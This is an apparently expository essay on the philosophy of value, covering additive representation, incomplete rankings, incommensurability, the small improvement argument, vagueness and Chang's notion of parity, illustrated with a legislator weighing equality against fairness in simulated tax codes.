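The view that equality is worth less, or nothing, in an unfair society is an example of complementary values. If this view is correct, a legislator can have a complete and transitive ranking of all societies that no sum represents. The usual example, which Bouyssou and Pirlot also give, is a meal. Most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so we can't say which wine is better until we know the main course. A preference for variety has the same effect over time. A person who prefers pizza to steak may still want steak tomorrow if she is having pizza today.

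Many decision analysts reply that such cases show only that someone chose the wrong attributes. In the meal example, they would make variety a separate attribute. In the tax example, they could replace equality among all 200 agents with equality among the 190 who pay their taxes. The legislator might then prefer more equality among these taxpayers regardless of how the evaders fare.

This is good advice and will often work, but I doubt that it can defend addition in general, because there is no limit on the redescriptions we may try. We could even treat the whole society as a single attribute, and independence would hold trivially because there would be nothing left to add. Each redescription also changes which values the score is about. A designer who set out to promote equality and now promotes equality among taxpayers should say so, and check that the new pair of values passes the test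 that the old pair failed.

### When one value outranks another

The Archimedean condition may fail if some values matter in a different way from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two such ideas from the philosopher James Griffin. In one, a value trumps another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other, however large. If fairness trumped equality, the procedure would stop at its first question, because no number of steps in equality would add up to one step in fairness. No Gini index would make up for one evader fewer in the poorest fifth.

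How serious this problem is depends on whether the trumping value comes in steps or varies continuously. If we measure fairness by a number of evaders from 0 to 10, a sum can still represent the ranking. For example, we can score each society by the number of evaders in the poorest fifth minus its Gini index. Two Gini indices always differ by less than 1, so equality only breaks ties in fairness. But counting each evader as 2 or 50 points would produce the same ranking, so the exchange rate would reflect only which value comes first.

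If fairness can take any value in a continuous range, no numerical score can represent the ranking, additive or otherwise. Each level of fairness would need its own separate stretch of the number line to hold the different degrees of equality at that level. Each stretch would contain at least one fraction that no other stretch contains. But a continuous range has more points than there are fractions, so no such score exists.

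Griffin's weaker idea, discontinuity, is that enough of one value outranks any amount of the other. Values related in this way can still be added. If equality is worth at most 4 units and fairness can be worth up to 10, a sufficiently fair society beats a perfectly equal one that has no fairness. In the other form of discontinuity, any amount of one value outranks further amounts of the other once we have enough of the latter. This is harder to represent by adding. Suppose that, once the Gini index is below 0.20, no further equality makes up for any loss of fairness. A scale that gives full marks to everything below 0.20 comes close to this, but it cannot show that the legislator would still choose the more equal of two equally fair societies.

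The philosopher David Wiggins describes a conception on which values are incommensurable if there is no general way in which they trade off across the whole range of situations. Conjoint measurement allows the exchange rate between two values to vary, as the legislator's answers show, but only with the levels of those values. If she would accept a rise of 0.06 in the Gini index for one more evader during a war but only 0.02 in peacetime, each situation needs its own pair of scales. A merged score for both situations would misrepresent her preferences in at least one.

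### Ranking without completeness

All of this assumes that the legislator has an answer to each question. She may not, and there are reasons beyond ordinary hesitation to think that sometimes no answer exists. A single score cannot represent a ranking that leaves two options unranked. *Multi-utility representations of incomplete preferences induced by set-valued risk measures* (2020) notes that incomplete preferences arise naturally in decisions with several criteria.

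We can still represent such a ranking with a family of functions. One option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the family assigns it at least as high a number. If two functions order the options differently, the options are unranked. For example, suppose the legislator is sure that a point of equality on Montes and Sierra's scale is worth at least as much as a point of fairness and at most twice as much, but can't be more precise. We can represent her ranking with two weighted means, one that gives equality and fairness the same weight and one that gives equality twice the weight of fairness.

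| Tax code | Equal weights | Equality counts double |
|---|---|---|
| Equality code | 0.335 | 0.54 |
| Fairness code | 0.765 | 0.71 |
| Merged-score code | 0.795 | 0.77 |
| Compatibility code | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The merged-score code is the best under both weightings and the equality code is the worst, so she can rank these two against all the others. The fairness code and the compatibility code swap order between the two weightings, so she leaves them unranked. We do not need to check the weights in between, because a mean in which equality counts, for example, one and a half times as much is a combination of the two in the table and cannot change any ranking on which both agree. The result does depend on the range of weights. If she thought that equality might count six times as much as fairness, the equality code would come first at that end of the range, and no single code would be best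 throughout.

Work on this kind of representation began with Aumann (1962), *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, which developed a counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice under uncertainty without assuming that people can compare any two alternatives. Aumann found this assumption, called completeness, "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He looked for a single function that gives the better option a higher number whenever one option is better. Such a function agrees with all the legislator's judgements, but it also ranks the pairs she left unranked, and we cannot tell from the numbers which pairs those are. Aumann (1964), a correction with the same title, reported that one of the theorems was false as stated. It holds under stronger conditions, for instance if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, as they do in the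 table.

A family of functions avoids this problem because it also records the gaps. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that a suitable family exists for preferences between lotteries, given a continuity condition and the independence axiom of expected utility theory. This axiom requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change their order, which is different from independence between values. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, studied how far the result extends. If a simulation has only finitely many possible final states, a simple continuity condition and a strong form of the independence axiom are enough to guarantee a suitable family. In some infinite cases they are not.

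These theorems justify averaging each function over simulated runs, but they do not show that each function is a sum over values. To show that, each function must separately pass the tests of conjoint measurement. Continuity also rules out trumping, as it does for a complete ranking, so such a family cannot represent a legislator who always puts fairness first if fairness varies continuously.

A family also has a drawback, because each additional function that is not a combination of the others can remove comparisons but never add any. If the legislator had no idea how to trade equality against fairness, her family of functions would have to include one for equality alone and another for fairness alone. She could not then rank any of the four tax codes above another, because none is Pareto-dominated.

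## Incommensurable and incomparable values

The legislator's family of functions shows which pairs of tax codes she leaves unranked, but it doesn't show why. She may need more time to think. There may be a right answer that she can't find, or her idea of a better society may be too vague to give one. Or perhaps neither code is better, but they aren't equally good either. Philosophers discuss all of these possibilities under the heading of incommensurability, but they disagree about what the word means.

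### Three claims under one name

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. The diagonal of a square is longer than its side, but no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. In their 2022 edited collection *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz trace the modern use of the word for values to a 1958 lecture by Isaiah Berlin, who suggested that conflicts between different kinds of liberty might be clashes between absolute and incommensurable values. By 1986, Bernard Williams had distinguished four meanings of such a claim, and James Griffin five.

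Three claims are relevant to alignment scores:

- No common unit: we can't measure amounts of equality and amounts of fairness in the same unit, as we can measure the masses of two objects in kilograms.
- No general exchange rate: no single rule says, for every situation, how much equality makes up for a given loss of fairness.
- Unranked options: of two particular tax codes, neither is better and they are not equally good.

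The claim about exchange rates is the one David Wiggins describes. It contradicts what Henry Richardson calls strong commensurability, the thesis that one common value gives a true ranking in every conflict. His thesis of weak commensurability is that some value gives a true ranking in each conflict, but it may be a different value each time. A legislator who accepts only the weak thesis might rank tax codes in wartime by how well they hold the country together, and in peacetime by how much freedom they leave people. She would have no general exchange rate between equality and fairness, but she could still rank every pair of codes she faced.

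According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wiggins calls choices without a general exchange rate "common or garden variety incommensurable" and choices in which no true ranking exists "circumstantially cum tragically incommensurable".

Authors use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" differently, so readers have to check which claim an author means. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whose work in the 1980s shaped the current debate, used the two words interchangeably for unranked options. Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, regrets this usage and reserves "incommensurable" for values that lack a common unit.

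| Where the word appears | What "incommensurable" means there |
|---|---|
| Raz | The options are unranked |
| Newest text of the Stanford Encyclopedia | The options are unranked |
| 2021 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia | There is no common unit |
| Chang | There is no common unit |
| Andersson and Herlitz | Any of several explanations of why options seem unranked |

It is clearest to say that values are incommensurable and that options are unranked.

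### Comparing without a common unit

We can sometimes compare options that serve different values even if those values have no common unit. Chang finds the contrary inference, from the lack of a common unit to the impossibility of comparison, in the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, among others, and gives a counterexample. Suppose that justice and mercy have no common unit. A state has a policy of punishing crimes in proportion to their seriousness, and a meter maid mercifully decides not to write somebody a parking ticket. We can see, without any unit of justice or mercy, that the policy does more than the meter maid's act to make the state politically legitimate.

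The comparison is about political legitimacy, which Chang calls its covering consideration. She argues that every comparison needs one. A stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, but it can be longer or heavier. Sometimes the covering consideration does not apply to one of the things, as when we ask whether rotten eggs taste better than the number nine. Chang calls such things noncomparable and thinks they have little philosophical interest, because nobody ever has to choose between them.

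One could object that the result in the meter maid example depends entirely on comparing the acts by legitimacy. Compared by kindness, the meter maid's act might rank higher. The example does show that the lack of a common unit doesn't by itself prevent comparison. But it doesn't show that we can compare two particular tax codes, because their covering consideration is equality and fairness together. Chang allows a covering consideration to consist of several values but leaves open how those values relate to each other, which is the question in dispute for the tax codes.

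Comparison is easier when the options are very different. Under a weighted sum, the equality code is better than the merged-score code only if equality counts more than about 4.8 times as much as fairness. Someone can be sure that equality counts less than that without knowing how much it counts.

Chang makes a similar point about values in the abstract. The happiness of a good romantic relationship contributes more to a person's life than the pleasure of her favourite dessert, but the best meal of her life may contribute more than a birthday greeting from a distant acquaintance. So even if happiness and the pleasure of eating were incomparable in general, we could still compare many instances of them. Chang also says that equality and fairness may be incomparable with respect to justice even though two policies before the US Congress are comparable in that respect.

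If two options are incomparable, they are also incommensurable. If we could measure their worth in one unit, the numbers would rank them.

### The small improvement argument

The most influential argument for unranked options is Raz's example of a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Chang named it the small improvement argument. Its steps are:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
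2. A slightly improved legal career, for example one with a slightly higher salary, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical career.
4. Therefore, the original two careers are not equally good either, so they are unranked.

Suppose that the original careers were equally good. Anything better than one of them would then be better than the other. The improved legal career is better than the original legal career, so it would also be better than the musical career, which contradicts the third step. Weight is different because if two parcels weigh exactly the same, adding a stamp to one makes it heavier than the other.

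Few people would dispute the second step. The argument depends mainly on the first and third steps, which rest on our judgement of examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a hint of the argument for preferences in work by Leonard Savage in 1954. Duncan Luce, who later helped invent conjoint measurement, published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, credit the first version to Ronald de Sousa, who used it in 1974 against the assumption that preferences are complete. Derek Parfit, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Raz applied it to value in the 1980s.

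It matters whether the argument is about preferences or value. If a legislator has no preference between two codes, even after a small improvement to one, we learn something about her preferences, whereas Raz's conclusion is about the value of the careers themselves.

The same argument applies to the tax codes. The legislator who counts equality between one and two times as much as fairness leaves the fairness code and the compatibility code unranked. If the fairness code were improved to score 0.61 on equality instead of 0.60, and still 0.93 on fairness, it would beat the compatibility code by 0.77 to 0.74 with equal weights, but lose by about 0.72 to 0.74 if equality counted double. The two codes would still be unranked, as in Raz's example. Equality would have to rise to about 0.645 before the improved code was at least as good under every weight she allows, and the size of that increase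 is a rough measure of the gap in her ranking.

The same doubt can arise within a single value. Amartya Sen, in a passage that Dorr and colleagues quote, suggests that our idea of inequality may be an incomplete ordering because inequality has many aspects. Suppose three people share €12, as €2, €5 and €5 in one society and as €3, €3 and €6 in another. Both societies have a Gini index of one sixth, so Montes and Sierra's formula gives them the same equality grade, 0.67. If the two richer people in the first society each give the poorest one cent, its Gini index falls and the formula gives it the higher grade. But the first society still has a very poor member and the second a very rich one. Somebody who couldn't say which was more unequal before the transfer, for that reason, would hardly be able to say after it.

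Other arguments for unranked options do not depend on small improvements. Raz held that some relationships partly consist in refusing certain exchanges, so a person willing to trade time with her spouse for money misunderstands what marriage is. This seems right about marriage, but a good reason not to compare two things is not a reason to think that no comparison between them is true.

### Choosing between unranked options

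In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz concluded that reason does not settle a choice between unranked options. For example, someone choosing between becoming a clarinettist and becoming a lawyer would make no mistake by choosing either. The choice still matters, since it will shape the rest of her life. Reasons rule out many careers, but the choice among those that remain is up to her.

On this view, no complete ordering is correct, and anyone who produces one has added something to the facts about value, perhaps for good practical reasons.

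Many philosophers find this troubling because they think we are justified in choosing an option only if it is at least as good as the alternatives. Chang warns that if incomparable options were common, much of what we choose would fall outside the scope of practical reason. Sen proposed a weaker requirement, that the chosen option not be worse than any alternative. Andersson and Herlitz illustrate it with a choice between an apple, a pear and an orange. The pear is better than the orange, and the apple is unranked with both. No fruit is at least as good as both of the others. Sen's rule excludes only the orange, which is worse than the pear.

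Chang also thinks that some unranked options are still comparable because they stand in a fourth relation, parity. The other replies to Raz use only the three familiar relations of better, worse and equally good, and try to explain why some pairs of options merely seem unranked.

### Ignorance

One reply is that one of the two careers is better, or they are exactly equally good, and we don't know which. In 1997, Donald Regan argued from the requirements of practical reason that all goods are comparable. Forrester (2022) defends the view that all apparent gaps come from ignorance in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*.

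Forrester's main argument is that this view leaves less to explain. Imagine a line of legal careers that runs from dreadful to superb, and compare each one with the same career as a clarinettist. The clarinettist's career is better than the worst legal careers and worse than the best. If some legal careers in the middle are unranked against it, there are two boundaries, one where the clarinettist's career stops being better and another where the legal career starts to be better. Forrester thinks that nothing could explain why these two boundaries fall where they do. If we are merely ignorant of how the middle careers compare, the ranking changes at only one point, and there seems to be a gap around it because our knowledge is limited.

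The usual objection to the ignorance view is that learning more doesn't remove the difficulty. Andersson and Herlitz say that studying the alternatives and asking experts won't tell us whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the better artist. Parfit held that if we knew all the facts, we would know that the comparison is imprecise. Defenders of the view can reply that some truths are impossible to find out. Some philosophers think, for example, that there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, although nobody can ever know it.

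In *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism, and Incomparability*, Flanigan and Halstead (2018) ask whether St Paul's Cathedral or the Eiffel Tower is more impressive, and observe that a tiny improvement to St Paul's does not seem to settle the question. According to Dorr and colleagues, Flanigan and Halstead argue that if vagueness in general is a kind of ignorance, then options must be comparable.

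The ignorance view is harder to accept in the tax simulation than in a choice of career, where we don't know many relevant facts, such as whether the lawyer will be bored. In the simulation, we know each tax code's average Gini index and average number of evaders in the poorest fifth. If only those two things matter, all we could still be ignorant of is the correct exchange rate between them. It is hard to see what would make one rate correct if no amount of evidence or reflection could reveal it.

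On this view, a correct complete ordering exists, so a merged score would order the codes either correctly or incorrectly, though we might never be able to tell which.

### Vagueness

A more popular reply is that "better than" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even after we count their hairs. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better than the musical one. Griffin took this view in 1986, and John Broome has developed it furthest. Raz thought that vagueness and truly unranked options both exist.

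On the vagueness view, the small improvement argument goes wrong at its first step, the claim that neither career is better. We are entitled to say only that neither is definitely better. It doesn't follow that neither is better, just as it doesn't follow that a man isn't bald if he isn't definitely bald. Luke Elson and Henrik Andersson add that everybody already accepts that words like "good" are vague, so if vagueness explains the examples, we don't need unranked options as well.

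#### The collapsing principle

Broome's original argument was bolder, since he tried to show that vagueness rules out unranked options. It relies on his collapsing principle. If it is false that y is better than x, but not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. His reason was that x has a clear advantage over y, and the slightest advantage makes something better, just as an object is heavier if it tips the scales even slightly.

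We can follow the argument on the line of legal careers.

1. Suppose that in the middle of the line there is a zone of careers that are truly unranked with the clarinettist's.
2. Because "better than" is vague, the upper edge of this zone is blurred. For some legal careers there, it is neither true nor false that they are better than the clarinettist's.
3. For these same careers, it is plainly false that the clarinettist's career is better, because that is already false of the worse careers inside the zone.
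4. By the collapsing principle, these legal careers are therefore better than the clarinettist's. So the edge was not blurred after all.

A zone of truly unranked careers would need sharp edges, which Broome found incredible, so he concluded that there is no such zone.

The weak point is the principle. Erik Carlson, Johan Gustafsson and Elson have all produced counterexamples to it. In Elson's example, he prefers to take holidays in large countries. All large countries are equally good for this purpose, and so are all countries that are not large. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. It is false that Ireland is better than France, because if France is large it is better than Ireland, and if it isn't, the two are equally good. But it is not false that France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is better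 than Ireland, and so that France is large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is not large.

Dorr and colleagues give an example unrelated to value. Sculptors are soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is currently indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not false that the statue is heavier. The principle then implies that the statue is heavier, so at least some of the crown is already part of it. If we compare the statue with all the bronze, including the crown, the principle implies that at least some of the crown is not yet part of it. Together, these results imply that only part of the crown has joined the statue, which nobody believes.

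Chang objects to the reason behind the principle. The picture of scales tipping assumes that goodness, like weight, is a quantity with a unit. If it isn't, a consideration in favour of x need not make x better.

In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Broome concedes that Elson has shown the principle is not universally true. He still thinks it may hold in ordinary cases, because Elson's example depends on an unusual preference. Others have proposed a weaker version, on which x must be at least as good as y. Elson's example does not refute this version, which still excludes unranked options, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it.

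#### Two choices and a bad result

Broome now relies more on a different argument, about a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France. The student could stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French Forces. Suppose that on the first day he could leave by a fairly safe route, but he decides to stay. On the second day only a more dangerous route is open, and he decides to leave. If both ways of leaving are unranked with staying, neither choice was wrong, even though together they led him to leave by the dangerous route when he could have left by the safe one, which is plainly worse.

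Broome thinks that the student must have gone wrong somewhere, and that only vagueness explains how. The tax codes provide a numerical version of the problem. Suppose the legislator first chooses the compatibility code over the improved fairness code. A year later, when the improved version is no longer available, she replaces the compatibility code with the original fairness code, which is worse than the improved version she turned down.

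On the vagueness view, her idea of a better society is vague between many exact weightings, each of which gives a complete ranking. A statement is definitely true if it is true under all these weightings. The table covers every weighting she allows, leaving aside exact ties.

| Weight of equality, if fairness has a weight of 1 | Improved fairness code against compatibility code | Original fairness code against compatibility code | Which choice was a mistake |
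|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.36 | Improved fairness code is better | Original fairness code is better | The first |
| 1.36 to 1.46 | Improved fairness code is better | Compatibility code is better | Both |
| 1.46 to 2 | Compatibility code is better | Compatibility code is better | The second |

She made a mistake under every weighting, so it is definitely true that she made one, although it is indeterminate which choice it was.

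This result supports the vagueness view only if we are already confident that the student or the legislator did something wrong. Someone who believes in unranked options can say that two blameless choices sometimes add up to a bad outcome. They could also add a rule against taking an option worse than one you have already turned down. Broome would resist such a rule, because he thinks the student can permissibly regret staying and leave by the worse route.

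#### Whether we can settle a hard choice by decree

Chang's chapter in the same collection raises a different objection to the vagueness view. If a man is borderline bald, we can settle the matter by stipulating that he counts as bald. But if somebody can't decide between careers in investment banking and interior design, stipulating that banking is better does not settle which is better. Some defenders of the vagueness view reply that the question only seems to remain open because so much is at stake. Chang answers with the example of a primary school teacher who has to judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Hardly anything is at stake, but an arbitrary stipulation still wouldn't settle the question.

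This is a real difference between "bald" and "better", but it may have nothing to do with gaps in rankings. Dorr and colleagues point out that the word "good" is vague. In a long series of careers, each slightly better than the last, some will be borderline cases of a good career. Yet a disagreement about where the good ones begin seems just as substantial as a disagreement about banking and design. If so, the trouble with stipulation arises because the subject is what is worth choosing, and this trouble is compatible with vagueness.

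On the vagueness view, it is definitely true that one of the two tax codes is better or that they are equally good, because this holds under every exact weighting, but no particular ordering is definitely the correct one. The legislator's two weighted means represent this situation as well as they represent truly unranked codes. When the two means disagree, Raz would say that neither code is better, and Broome would say that it is indeterminate which is better.

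### Whether "better" leaves room for gaps

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue that unranked options are impossible because of how comparative words work. Their principle, which they call Comparability, covers every adjective that comes in degrees. On this principle, if two things can both be assessed for how funny, healthy or good they are, one is at least as funny, healthy or good as the other.

Some of their evidence comes from inferences that everybody seems to accept, such as "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's." If the two papers could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. Relations that can fail to hold in either direction don't support such inferences. For example, nobody concludes from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that your computer is part of my carburettor.

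Their strongest argument uses Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. It is hard to deny that a good career is better than one that isn't. But the principle is a problem for Raz's example.

1. Consider a long series of careers as a clarinettist that differ only in salary, in steps of $10 a year, from one that is not good to one that is.
2. If the small improvement argument works for one neighbouring pair in the series, it should work for all of them. So for each pair, there is some legal career that is unranked with both.
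3. Somewhere in the series there is a neighbouring pair in which the higher-paid career is good and the lower-paid one is not.
4. Take the legal career that is unranked with both. If it is good, it is better than the lower-paid musical career. If it isn't good, the higher-paid musical career is better than it.
5. In both cases, the legal career is ranked against one of the pair, which contradicts the second step.

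Defenders of unranked options could say that the small improvement argument fails at exactly the point where careers become good, but the same problem arises for "very good" and "extremely good". There would have to be many such points, and nothing about the examples suggests any. Defenders could instead reject Strong Monotonicity, as Gustafsson has done for "good". Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to the arguments based on this principle and defend the possibility of incomparable options. Rejecting the principle means saying that a good career is sometimes no better than one that isn't good. People who find the lawyer and clarinettist example compelling may accept this, especially if the exceptions occur only close to the border.

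Dorr and colleagues attribute the apparent gaps mostly to vagueness. They note that people who describe unranked options tend to hedge, saying that we "might claim" that neither is better. They also think the small improvement argument proves too much. Suppose the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, so the committee will have to look at their writing. It would be silly to object that one more semester of teaching would then have made one CV better than the other. We often ignore small differences when we call things "equally good", and the argument may work only because it draws our attention to them halfway through.

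If Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl are right, a correct complete ordering exists for anything we can truly call "better", though vagueness may make it indeterminate which one it is. They derive further controversial conclusions from Comparability in a companion paper, and acknowledge that opponents may treat these conclusions as extra reasons to reject it.

Their principle does not cover comparisons joined by "and", which matters for alignment scores. They imagine one book that is more edifying than another but less entertaining, so neither is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. They say this is not a counterexample, because "at least as edifying and entertaining" is really two comparisons. Similarly, even if Comparability is true, it may be that neither the fairness code nor the compatibility code is at least as equal and fair as the other. A designer who wants to know only whether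 one code serves both values at least as well as another can therefore leave the two codes unranked without breaking any rule about comparatives. The principle applies once she asks which code is better, but it does not tell her how to weigh the two values.

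## Parity as a fourth comparative relation

Raz concluded that the lawyer's and the clarinettist's careers are incomparable because neither is better and they are not equally good. This follows only if better, worse and equally good are the only ways two things can compare. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis and points out that those who explain hard comparisons by ignorance or vagueness share it. Chang believes there is a fourth relation, parity, which holds when two options are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good.

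If Ruth Chang is right that two things can be on a par, a single score will misrepresent some comparisons, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger than the other.

For Chang, the dispute over parity is about more than the meaning of "comparable". She asks us to imagine someone who recognises only "better" and "worse". This person would have to call two equally good essays incomparable, which would be a mistake. We might have overlooked parity in the same way. Chang counts two things as comparable if some positive relation holds between them, meaning one that describes how they are related. "Not worse than" is a negative relation, since it only rules something out.

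### From Talentlessi to Michelangelo

Chang's main example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Suppose that neither was, and that they were not equally creative either, because a slightly more creative Michelangelo would still not be more creative than Mozart. Then they must be either incomparable or on a par. Her chaining argument tries to rule out incomparability.

1. Imagine Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable.
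2. Imagine a long line of sculptors from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, in which each differs from the next only by a small amount in a single respect.
3. Between two very different things, a small change in a single respect cannot turn comparability into incomparability.
4. So Mozart is comparable with the second sculptor in the line, and therefore with the third, and so on up to Michelangelo.
5. Mozart and Michelangelo are therefore comparable, although none of the three familiar relations holds between them. A fourth relation must hold.

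The argument depends on the third step, which Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. She finds it hard to believe that careers in hang gliding and corporate law could stop being comparable because one became very slightly better in one way.

Chang accepts that the principle has exceptions. Suppose we cannot weigh your welfare against mine, so we call one state better than another only if it is better for one of us and worse for neither. A state in which you have 10 and I have 9 is then incomparable with one in which you have 9 and I have 10. But if your welfare in the second state rises from 9 to 10, that state becomes better, so a small change in one respect has made the two states comparable. She therefore limits the principle to cases in which we can balance the relevant respects against each other.

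This limit matters for the tax codes. A legislator with no idea how to trade equality against fairness can use only the rule about your welfare and mine, and the chaining argument gives her no reason to think that any two codes are on a par. The argument could apply to the legislator who gives equality between one and two times as much weight as fairness, since she balances the two values, though imprecisely.

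### Whether a small change can end comparability

Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, argues that the principle fails even with Chang's exceptions. He uses careers that differ in two respects as examples.

| Career | Salary | Working environment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 5 |

Career C is worse than B in both respects, so the two are plainly comparable. If we raise C's salary a little at a time, it eventually becomes career A, and by Chang's principle A must be comparable with B. Until the salary passes 5, B is at least as good in both respects and we don't have to trade anything off. But after that we have to decide how much salary makes up for a worse environment, and Raz and Chang disagree about whether anyone can do that.

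Chang could start the line higher up, with a career that pays a little more than B but has a much worse environment. If B is clearly better than this career, we have compared across the two values from the beginning. Boot replies that if the extra pay is only a few cents, we have ignored it and compared only the environments. If the extra pay is substantial, he doubts that preferring this career would be irrational. Even if it would be, reason settles the choice between B and this career but not between B and A. Some philosophers regard exactly that difference as the mark of incomparability, so Chang cannot assume that it is irrelevant to comparability.

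Boot's objection works well against a line that starts with Talentlessi, who may be worse than Mozart in every respect. It is less convincing against a line with the higher start. Somebody who agrees that B beats a career with noticeably better pay has weighed some difference in salary against some difference in working environment, but this does not show that every such pair of differences can be weighed.

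The relation between Mozart and the sculptors also has to change somewhere in the line, since Talentlessi is worse than Mozart and Michelangelo is on a par with him. If small differences can change "worse" to "on a par", we need a reason to think they cannot change "worse" to "incomparable". Chang's reason is that comparable things always have some difference in value, even if that difference is zero, whereas incomparable things have no difference in value, not even zero. She thinks a slight change is too weak to remove such a difference. A defender of incomparability may reply that this just restates the disputed principle.

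*Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) compares the chaining argument with sorites arguments, which go wrong because they rely on vague words like "rich". In one such argument, someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so someone with a million pounds is not rich. Chang had expected the comparison. She suggested that "comparable" may not be vague, since things cannot be more or less comparable, and argued at length that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative".

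Elson answers that "comparable" may itself be vague. Mozart and Michelangelo might be definitely incomparable while some lesser sculptors are borderline cases, neither clearly comparable with Mozart nor clearly incomparable. Each step along the line would then look harmless, just as each extra pound does, but the conclusion would still be false. If "comparable" is precise instead, Elson thinks the argument either begs the question or will not persuade anyone who doubts its conclusion. This seems right, because if the boundary is precise, saying that no small step crosses it amounts to saying that there are no incomparable sculptors in the line, which the argument was supposed to prove.

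Andersson's *Parity and Comparability* (2016) also challenges this stage of Chang's case, and argues that if his objections are sound, her argument for parity fails. These objections don't rule out parity, but without the chaining argument, cases in which slightly improving one option doesn't make it better than the other could equally be cases of incomparability or vagueness.

### Why parity cannot be a tie

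Suppose a programmer accepts parity and records it as a tie. The legislator leaves the compatibility code unranked against both the fairness code and its slightly improved version. If both pairs are on a par, all three codes must get the same score, even though the improved fairness code is better than the original.

Equality is transitive, so if two codes are each as good as a third, they are as good as each other. Parity is not transitive, so equal scores cannot represent it. Recording parity whenever two scores are close also fails, because the two versions of the fairness code would have very close scores and the program would wrongly record them as on a par.

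Another approach gives each code a range of numbers. One code is better than another if its whole range lies higher, and the two are on a par if their ranges overlap. This works for the three codes because the compatibility code can have a long range that overlaps both of the others. It fails if we add an improved compatibility code, with an equality score of 0.75 instead of 0.74, that is also on a par with both versions of the fairness code.

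1. The improved fairness code is better than the original, so its range starts above the point where the original's range ends.
2. The compatibility code overlaps the improved fairness code, so its range ends no lower than the improved fairness code's range starts.
3. The improved compatibility code is better than the compatibility code, so its range starts higher still.
4. The improved compatibility code's range therefore lies wholly above the original fairness code's, although the two are supposed to be on a par.

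Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005) gives a mathematical proof that ranges of value are incompatible with parity.

### Imprecise equality and ignorance

Derek Parfit proposed something similar to parity. He imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. One poet is slightly better than the other, and neither the weaker poet nor the novelist is worse than the other. Parfit thought that the better poet might still not be better than the novelist. He described the weaker poet and the novelist as roughly equal, and later as imprecisely equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he insisted that this imprecision does not come from vague concepts and would remain even if we knew all the facts.

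On Chang's reading, Parfit keeps the three familiar relations and allows each to be precise or imprecise, which gives six in all. A novelist could be imprecisely better than a poet, for example. Parity is supposed to be a separate relation, not an imprecise form of equality. The two are hard to distinguish because Parfit's account is brief and because imprecise equality, like parity, is not transitive and can still hold after one item is slightly improved.

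Small improvements do not separate parity from ignorance either, since we may be as unsure about the improved option as we were about the original. Chang therefore looks for a comparison in which ignorance is implausible. Suppose you taste coffee and jasmine tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. Nobody has better evidence than you about how the drinks taste to you, so you seem unlikely to be missing any relevant fact. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that your memory of the coffee may fade while you drink the tea, as he had found when comparing whiskies. Chang suggests comparing two dresses instead, since you can see both at once.

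A sceptic could accept all this and still think that ignorance explains the important cases, such as careers and just distributions. Chang replies with a hiring committee that has read everything two philosophers have written, consulted widely and concluded that neither shows more talent. The committee has positive evidence that neither is better, rather than merely lacking evidence that one is. This reply is weaker than the one about coffee and tea, because a committee can be wrong about talent, whereas you can hardly be wrong about what you enjoy.

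### Parity as permission to prefer either

Chang describes her 2002 argument as only half of the case for parity, because it does not explain what the relation is. Other philosophers have tried to explain parity using ideas that everybody already accepts.

Wlodek Rabinowicz, developing a proposal by Joshua Gert, defines value by the preferences it is rational to have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view is that one option is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. On this account, you may prefer the legal career and your sister the musical one without either of you being mistaken.

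Rabinowicz's account allows for many more than four relations. A person comparing two options can prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent or have no preference at all. Any non-empty set of these four attitudes could be the permissible set, which gives 15 possibilities. One of them, in which the only permissible attitude is to have no preference, would be a natural way to understand incomparability. He treats the 15 as logical possibilities, some of which may never occur. He defines Parfit's imprecise equality in the same way as Chang's parity, so on his account the two philosophers were describing the same relation.

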